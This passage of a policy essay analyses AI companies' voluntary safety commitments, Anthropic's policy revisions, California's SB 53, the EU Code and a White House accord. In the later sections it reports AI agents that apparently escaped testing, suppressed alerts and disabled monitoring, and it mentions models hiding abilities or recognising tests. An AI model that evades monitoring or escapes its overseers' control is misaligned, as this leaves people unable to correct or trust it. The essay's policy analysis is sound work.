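The size of this effect depends on how much a company loses by declaring that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose it would lose 150, in lawsuits and lost trust, if it failed to declare a threshold that the model had crossed. If declaring leads to a pause that costs 100, a company that only wants to minimise its expected losses will declare when it thinks the chance of a crossing is above two-thirds. If declaring leads instead to extra reports and safety work that cost 30, it will declare when it thinks the chance is above 20 percent. The company's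 response is milder in the second case, but it admits the danger much sooner.

Anthropic's record fits this argument fairly well. On 10 February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's first threshold for automated AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would double the pace of AI progress.

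In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the higher threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus, filed on 10 November. In it, Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold by itself. Under the company's old policy, declaring that it had met the threshold could have forced a pause.

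There are other explanations for the timing. The models had improved a great deal since February, and Anthropic had twice revised the definition of the threshold. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and many investors would welcome news that AI was speeding up its research. Karnofsky's argument is plausible, but one declaration can't show how much the threat of a pause had affected earlier declarations.

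### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the old policy, and a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without similar ones. Read literally, the policy never committed Anthropic to an unconditional pause.

Critics reply that Anthropic's employees described the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects examples. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When a sceptic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that they were "very clear" and that the sceptic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were,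 and that he had not promised they would never move.

Ruben Bloom, another critic, says that in 2022 Anthropic employees justified their work to him by saying the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic did so anyway, the safety policy became the new reason not to worry. According to thezvi, people had relied on the earlier assurance when making major decisions about their lives and about whether to support Anthropic, and the company did little to correct them.

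This complaint points to a general weakness of voluntary promises. An if-then promise places little burden on a company until its condition is close, so it can help with recruitment for years before it delays a single model. A company that withdraws the promise just before it becomes burdensome keeps most of what it gained. Outsiders who expect this should give less credit for promises about the distant future and more for precautions that already burden the company.

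Even some of the critics thought Anthropic was right to change the policy. Habryka called the old version unworkable and said that pausing only because the policy required it would be a mistake, but he wanted the company held accountable for promising something it would not do. thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the rule on the day it applied. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, admitted that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

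Williams and Freund came round to a similar view after reacting negatively at first. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, because using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still worried that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the public and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high but defends the release would not have the same effect.

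They also thought Anthropic could have promised more with little sacrifice, for example a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability. These options weaken the claim that competition explains the whole retreat, since requiring board approval would give rivals almost no advantage.

The public hardly seems to have punished Anthropic. Two days after publishing the new policy, the company refused the Pentagon's terms and gained many new users, most of whom had probably never heard of the pause commitment. Only a small group of specialists felt betrayed, though some of them influence where safety researchers choose to work.

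### How the new commitments have held up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four more revisions to the policy between April and July. In April, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic stated that it might still pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve who conducts it, which makes it harder for managers to choose friendly reviewers.

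In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since the July revision, it has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the others receive a version with a few redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important, though many could still notice and report it.

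The company has also published what it said it would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers both unreleased and public models and has a section on the weaknesses of its own argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals by early April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met another in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to match or beat everything outsiders had found through the company's bug bounty programme.

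Anthropic chose these goals and judged its own success, so meeting them is weaker evidence than passing an outsider's test. It had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting the red-teaming goal, which suggests the goal wasn't trivial. Like the changes before 2026, these commitments mostly require Anthropic to study and explain risks, and none of them would stop a model.

### When does it pay to go first?

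A simple game shows why a company might keep one safeguard and abandon another. Two developers each earn 10. A safeguard costs 3, and a company that adopts it alone loses another 4 in sales to its rival but earns a reputational gain, r. Each developer without the safeguard lowers each company's expected earnings by 4, because an accident at either would bring lawsuits and tougher laws on both. The table shows one company's total in each case.

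| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | 7 | −1 + r |
| **Company does not adopt** | 10 | 2 |

Both companies are better off if both adopt the safeguard (7 each) than if neither does (2 each). But without a reputational gain, the first company to adopt it drops from 2 to −1, so going first is worthwhile only if the reputational gain, r, is more than 3. If the safeguard costs 8 instead of 3, r has to be more than 8.

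A company might also go first because it expects its rival to follow. Even without any reputational gain, adopting the cheap safeguard is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above 37.5 percent. The safeguard that costs 8 is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to follow, because each company would then earn only 2. The hope of starting a race to the top can therefore justify cheap safeguards but not the most expensive ones. However, the game includes only harm to the companies, so the public might still be much safer if both adopted the expensive safeguard.

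Anthropic followed this pattern in February. It kept its Level 3 safeguards, which it says it could put in place alone at reasonable cost, and gave up its commitment to stop state-backed hackers. Security strong enough to stop those hackers would have done little for its reputation anyway, because outsiders can't see it.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the gain from going first is larger than people think. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. His account is useful evidence of how a reputation for care might influence rivals, but it comes from someone with a strong interest in believing it, and he doesn't name the practices that spread this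 way. The candidates may also have had reasons other than the one Amodei asked them to give, such as pay.

Amodei also concedes that this influence works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that wants its rivals to adopt safer practices therefore has a reason to avoid any precaution that would make it lose the lead, including a pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

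A company can try to escape this game with a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if rivals don't match them. Anthropic's clause has broadened with each major version of its policy. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

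Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances. For models capable of dramatically speeding up research, it will delay development if necessary in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
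- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection.

Neither condition applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also when a pause would harm Anthropic most. The second condition is hard to meet even if most companies behave well. If each of three competitors independently has a 70 percent chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all three will is only 34 percent.

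In the two-developer game, the same willingness to cooperate can produce the best or the worst joint result, depending on where the companies start. If both have adopted the cheap safeguard and each will drop it when the other does, cheating is unattractive. A company that secretly stops gets 10 instead of 7 until its rival finds out, and 2 after that. If discovery takes three months, the company gains 3 in the first quarter and loses 5 in every later quarter. But if neither company has adopted the safeguard and each is waiting for proof that the other has, both stay at 2.

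OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. If every company followed a clause like this, safeguards could still weaken, but a company that lowered its own would have to stay more protective than the developer it was responding to.

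Google DeepMind's framework from the same year is less specific. Under it, the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. In Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the most serious level of danger only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so an ability people can already get elsewhere may not count. If a rival releases a more dangerous model, Meta can therefore become less strict without invoking any exception.

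The clauses would be more reassuring if breaking a joint promise carried a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models such penalties. In the model, developers race for a decisive lead, and ignoring safety is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the gains. Developers may agree to act safely, and either their peers or an institution punishes those who sign and then cheat. In a short race, this arrangement produced good results for society across the conditions examined. Punishing all risk-taking sometimes did worse, because it also slowed developers when the benefits of speed outweighed the danger.

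The same result holds for the cheap safeguard in the two-developer game. Once both companies have signed, a company that cheats gets 10 instead of 7, so a penalty of more than 3 is enough to prevent cheating. Anthropic made its 2023 promise without a matching signed commitment from its rivals, and the only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment. The 2024 Seoul pledge had many signatories but still no penalty.

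*To Regulate or Not* (2020), an earlier model by the same group, found that the length of the race also matters. If a developer can gain a decisive lead quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, leaving society worse off. Amodei writes that everything is now happening faster. If developers share that belief, they are increasingly tempted to drop slow or expensive safeguards, whether or not it is correct. These models omit many factors, such as lawsuits, staff resignations and governments that own a stake in the outcome, so they are better at showing the direction of a pressure than its strength.

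### Broken rules and falling grades

Anthropic changed its rule before breaking it, but the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, alleges that other developers have broken rules that were still in place. It accuses xAI of breaching the honesty threshold in xAI's own framework, and Google of falling short of its commitments with Gemini 3 Deep Think. These are accusations, not findings by a court or regulator, and the companies may interpret their own frameworks differently.

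In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit requiring its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a standard test. That limit is lenient, but anyone with access to the model and the test can check whether xAI meets it. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A company that expects critics to hold it to its commitments therefore has a reason to make them vaguer, which is another way a commitment can weaken.

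The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found in its July 2026 index that companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators.

Grades like these are, by themselves, a poor measure of whether a company has weakened its commitments. If all 37 indicators counted equally, dropping a pause commitment would affect less than 3 percent of a company's score, and the company could make up the loss by publishing one more kind of report. With only seven reviewers, one harsh reviewer can also noticeably shift an average. Anthropic ranked first a few months after withdrawing its central promise. That ranking may compare Anthropic fairly with its rivals, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic itself had become more or less careful. Comparing the text of each commitment with its previous version provides better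 evidence.

### A pause without a promise

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to do so. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

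The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as Anthropic said in November, a two-week delay would set the company back more in this use than in any other.

The six-week delay counts against the harshest criticism of the February rewrite. In April, thezvi predicted that Anthropic would press ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit being wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

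Outsiders can't easily verify how long training was delayed, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. The pause in releases came three weeks after the date on the system card for its newest model, so at first it lost the company few sales. Anthropic also had plenty of reasons to want publicity, since it had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, Congress was considering new restrictions on AI, and Amodei presented these steps as a model for legislation. But investors who had just bought shares were unlikely to welcome a delay, so the announcement is a more convincing signal than another published policy would have been.

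The delay also weakens the assumption that a company will be careful only if it has promised to be. Under its old policy, Anthropic had a duty to pause in certain circumstances and never did. It chose to pause nine months after removing that duty. However, it can also end the pause or abandon the waiting period whenever it chooses, without changing its policy. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but on 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as the current one.

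## What happens when a voluntary promise becomes legally binding?

Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment in February 2026, and can end its current delay whenever it likes, because both were voluntary. However, if a large developer breaks a promise in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state can fine it. That should make such promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

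### How SB 53 works

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

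A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to:

1. write a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of models it uses in-house;
2. publish the framework and follow it;
3. review it at least once a year;
4. publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
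5. make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

None of these duties requires a particular level of safety. A company could choose a very high danger threshold and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it described them honestly and did what it had described. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Even the clause encouraging companies to exceed industry best practice applies only to what they disclose about a new model, not to how well they protect it.

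The rule on changes is also lenient. A company can weaken its framework first and publish the new version up to 30 days later. It must give a reason for the change, but no official has to accept that reason.

### Why a company might promise less

Suppose a company would gain goodwill worth 5 by promising to delay any model that fails a certain test. It sees a 10 percent chance that it will break the promise and lose 20 from the embarrassment. The expected loss is 2, so the company expects a net gain of 3 and makes the promise.

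If the promise becomes legally binding, a breach would cost another 40 in penalties, legal fees and managers' time. The expected cost rises to 6, more than the goodwill is worth, so the company leaves the promise out. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, because the threat of liability discourages something lawmakers never meant to prevent.

If the company saw only a 5 percent chance of a breach, the expected cost would be 3 and it would still make the promise. The law therefore discourages the promises that a company is least confident of keeping. Outsiders lose some ambitious commitments, but they can rely more on those that remain. They may also value a binding promise more because breaking it is expensive. If the goodwill rose from 5 to 7, the first company would gain 1 by making the promise.

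A company can avoid this choice by putting cautious promises in the document the law requires and ambitious ones in a separate, voluntary document. The voluntary document still earns it goodwill.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply. Anthropic said the framework would address SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy.

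The strongest criticism is in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, who writes for the campaign group the Midas Project. The table compares the compliance framework with the version of the voluntary policy in force that December.

| Subject | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | The same four kinds of weapon; automated AI research; cyber operations assessed, but with no formal threshold |
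| Measuring danger | Risk tiers | Capability thresholds |
| What follows when a model reaches a level | An approach to safeguards, none of them binding according to Gallagher | A stricter set of safeguards |
| Safeguards not ready | No binding consequence, on the same reading | Pause training and release |
| Changing the text | Published justification within 30 days | At Anthropic's discretion |
| Penalty for not following it | Up to $1 million per violation | None written into SB 53 for a voluntary policy |

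The compliance framework is weaker on safeguards but in some ways broader. The dangers it covers closely match the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which suggests that Anthropic's lawyers started from the statute. Anthropic may have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the voluntary policy in February 2026 because the compliance framework had covered them since December. This is only a guess, but it would mean the company moved those subjects into a binding document rather than abandoning them.

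Anthropic says it kept the voluntary policy separate so it could describe what best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company may not know whether a new safeguard will work, and it will experiment less if every failed experiment breaks the law.

Gallagher sees the arrangement as a way to keep strict promises from becoming legally enforceable. Her description of the result is hard to dispute, since the detailed commitments were voluntary and the binding ones left Anthropic a lot of discretion. She also argues that if the most safety-conscious developer responds to the law by minimising its commitments, the others will do the same.

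SB 53 may still apply to the voluntary policy to some extent, because it separately bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic told the public that it was following its voluntary policy when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general could probably use this clause against it. A promise that Anthropic sincerely made and later abandoned would be a harder case, because the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Legislators added that exemption to address opponents' concerns.

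The law also defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The voluntary policy seems to fit that definition too. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company with two such documents may choose which one counts as its framework, so the attorney general could argue that both do.

Employees have less protection when a promise is only voluntary. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who handle these risks for reporting a breach of the law, including a breach of the legal framework. If Anthropic broke only its voluntary policy, an employee who reported it would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company was creating a specific and substantial danger to the public to be protected. Anthropic has its own channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but that channel is also voluntary, so the company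 could change or close it.

In its December announcement, Anthropic said that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning these practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it publicly dropped its own pause commitment. If that commitment had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both anyway. The two-document arrangement therefore made little difference in this case. It would have mattered more if Anthropic had broken the commitment while it was still in force.

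### Did other developers separate their promises?

OpenAI seems to have let SB 53 apply to its main safety policy, at least at first. Critics who accused the company of breaking the law in February 2026 cited its Preparedness Framework, which it has used since 2023. OpenAI reportedly responded that the critics had misread the framework, and did not argue that it was voluntary.

There is less evidence about Google, Meta and xAI. Gallagher examines Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but describes separate voluntary and legal documents only at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the other companies had only one document each, because she was mainly looking for broken rules. Her article doesn't examine Meta's framework. For now, keeping two documents appears to be Anthropic's practice rather than the industry's.

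The other companies' disputes show why a lawyer might prefer vague wording. A week after xAI set a 50 percent limit on dishonest answers in a standard test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. SB 53 was not yet in force for either release. If xAI made the same promise in its legal framework and then exceeded the limit, an enforcer would need little more than the test result and the framework's text.

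Google's wording is more open to dispute. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated model scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher thinks this called for a new published risk evaluation. Google first answered that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. Its framework sets no numerical threshold for a "material" increase, and one test can't show that a model has become more dangerous.

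### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

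The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI had conceded in its safety report for the model that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, Gallagher writes. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous." It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. It concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have it.

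Critics objected to both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because its previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

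Calvin's point is stronger because OpenAI could easily have changed its framework. It could have added the words about autonomy, released the model the same day, and published the change with a short justification within 30 days. The Midas Project could then have complained that the promise was weaker, but it would not have had much of a legal case. Instead, OpenAI put its explanation in the safety report released with the model.

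OpenAI's claim that it misunderstood its own text in good faith would also be a limited defense, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements but not failures to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required. A company that writes "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is less likely to lose that argument than one that names the safeguards and the level of danger at which it will apply them.

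Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. By late September, Bonta was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). In November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The February dispute therefore remains unsettled, and developers still don't know how a court would read an ambiguous framework.

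### How much a breach could cost

Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion by early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes. Its revenue has probably grown since, which would make the penalty even less significant. For a developer that only just meets the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

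A single incident could involve several violations if, for example, a company broke its framework, misled the public about it and published an incomplete report. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations that continue for weeks or affect several models, so the total could exceed $1 million. But it would take 600 maximum penalties to reach 3 percent of $20 billion.

This weakens the simplest argument for a chilling effect. If a company would drop a valuable promise to avoid a $1 million fine, it must also expect other consequences. The evidence from paper mills suggests that small fines can change behaviour when a regulator imposes them visibly. A court ruling that a developer broke its own safety rules would embarrass the company and give other claimants a document to use in their own cases. But SB 53's fine alone is too small to explain much caution at the largest developers.

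### Europe sets more of the content

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes it harder for companies to reduce their legal risk by promising little. Under its safety and security chapter, a signer agrees to train, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to improve the safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The signer still has discretion because it writes its own test of what is acceptable, but it can't leave systemic risk out of its commitments.

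Anthropic had signed the Code in 2025, so it was still bound by a looser version of the pause commitment after it removed that commitment from its voluntary policy.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed the whole Code when it opened in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting to other parts, particularly the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta therefore gave up a standard way of showing that it complies with the Act, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements.

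Under the Act, signers can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance until formal technical standards exist. Companies that have not signed must show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For xAI, these advantages apply to safety but not to transparency or copyright.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. It has had the power to impose fines since August 2026, but its reported steps so far are questions, including those it put to OpenAI and Anthropic in November even though both had signed the whole Code. The Commission can also fine a company solely for ignoring a formal request or answering it misleadingly.

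The comparison with California is imperfect because signers of the EU Code send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company may promise officials something in confidence that it would not promise if campaigners and rivals' lawyers could read it. If EU frameworks turn out to be stricter than California ones, confidentiality could be as much the reason as the Code's minimum content.

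### When a broken promise counts as deception

Ordinary consumer law may be a bigger threat to developers than SB 53. The first page of Bonta's November complaint against OpenAI gives unfair competition and public nuisance as its legal grounds and doesn't mention SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.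 No court has ruled on the deception claims.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's business and make the company give up profits from the practices in question. Either could cost far more than $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. California's unfair competition law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring the same $1 million penalty. A court may count violations partly by how many people a company misled, and the state generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

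Other governments can use similar laws. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's suit over ChatGPT has ten counts, including one for deceptive acts. According to Duball's October article, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the US Federal Trade Commission has reportedly been investigating OpenAI and other developers too.

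These laws apply to blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies as well as to documents that SB 53 requires. Putting an ambitious promise in a separate document gives a company little protection if the state can show that the promise misled customers. Anthropic's arrangement reduces the risk of a fine for failing to follow the framework, but leaves the risk of a deception claim, which could be more expensive.

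Openness can add to the risk. OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Boone reports that Bonta used both against the company. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

However, saying nothing would not remove a company's legal risk. The same complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by supplying mostly public information, blog posts and heavily summarised records. The public nuisance claim is based on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, regardless of what it told its customers. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack, and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. A company in this position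 can reduce its legal risk by making accurate statements and keeping them up to date.

### Telling a chilling effect from careful drafting

Lawyers normally write legal documents more narrowly than engineers write policies, so a thin compliance framework isn't enough to show that SB 53 discouraged safety. If the law only changed the drafting, Anthropic would keep the same safeguards and voluntary promises but describe fewer of them in its California framework. If the law discouraged safety, the company would promise less overall, or do less, than it would have without the law.

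By this standard, Anthropic's choice in December 2025 looks more like drafting. It left the voluntary policy in place, including the pause commitment. Chilling doesn't explain the later removal of that commitment well either, because Anthropic had already kept it out of the legal framework. The company's stated reasons for the removal were competition, ambiguous thresholds and the lack of government help. Fear of a deception suit could have contributed, but Anthropic didn't mention it, and a company with that fear might be expected to make its promise vaguer rather than attract attention by dropping a famous one.

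A better test would compare many frameworks before and after a law took effect. Suppose developers above California's revenue threshold removed 30 percent of their checkable promises in the following year, and developers below it removed 20 percent. The law might then account for about 10 percentage points, and competition or politics for the other 20. This comparison could still mislead, because larger companies tend to have more capable models, which puts them closer to the point where their promises become burdensome. It would be most convincing for companies just above and just below the threshold, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable answer.

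The type of promise a company removes can also help show whether it is responding to legal risk or competition. Companies worried about enforcement would probably start with deadlines, numerical limits and named safeguards, which are the easiest to enforce, and keep phrases such as "where appropriate". Companies under competitive pressure would probably remove mainly promises that delay a model or cost a lot, even if they are vague. Deleting an inexpensive but precise promise, such as a date for publishing test results, would therefore suggest legal caution. If the company still published the results on the same dates, the law would have changed what it was willing to guarantee without changing what it did.

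OpenAI's lobbying is some evidence against a strong chilling effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, a month after the hack, though it had opposed the law. A company that found binding promises very threatening would be unlikely to ask for a broader law. But OpenAI badly needed to look responsible that month. It may also have expected a tougher law regardless and preferred to help write it. In September the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho.

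## How should rules be designed if some companies will exceed them?

A good rule makes the least careful developers do more without giving the most careful ones a reason to do less. SB 53 is weak on the first goal because a company can comply while promising little. It may also be weak on the second if the threat of a penalty leads companies to leave out ambitious promises. Seven possible remedies come up in the debate over frontier AI, and six companies are already trying some of them under a pledge they signed at the White House in September 2026.

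### The White House accord

President Trump published the pledge on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, under which each company has to:

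1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed;
3. bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding." Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and quoted Zuckerberg calling it "a start."

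The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance.

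These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But the companies set no date for finishing an audit, and an auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. It has also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

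### A legal minimum with real content

The most direct remedy for weak promises is a law that sets the standard itself. For example, it could forbid a company from releasing a model if independent experts, given a month and full access, can get it to help with a biological weapon. Companies could promise more than the law requires, but not less.

The evidence comes mainly from other industries. Paper mills with fixed discharge limits mostly stayed far below them, while Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that let members choose their own targets, did not reduce pollution. This favours limits set from outside, though water pollution is much easier to measure than the danger posed by an AI model.

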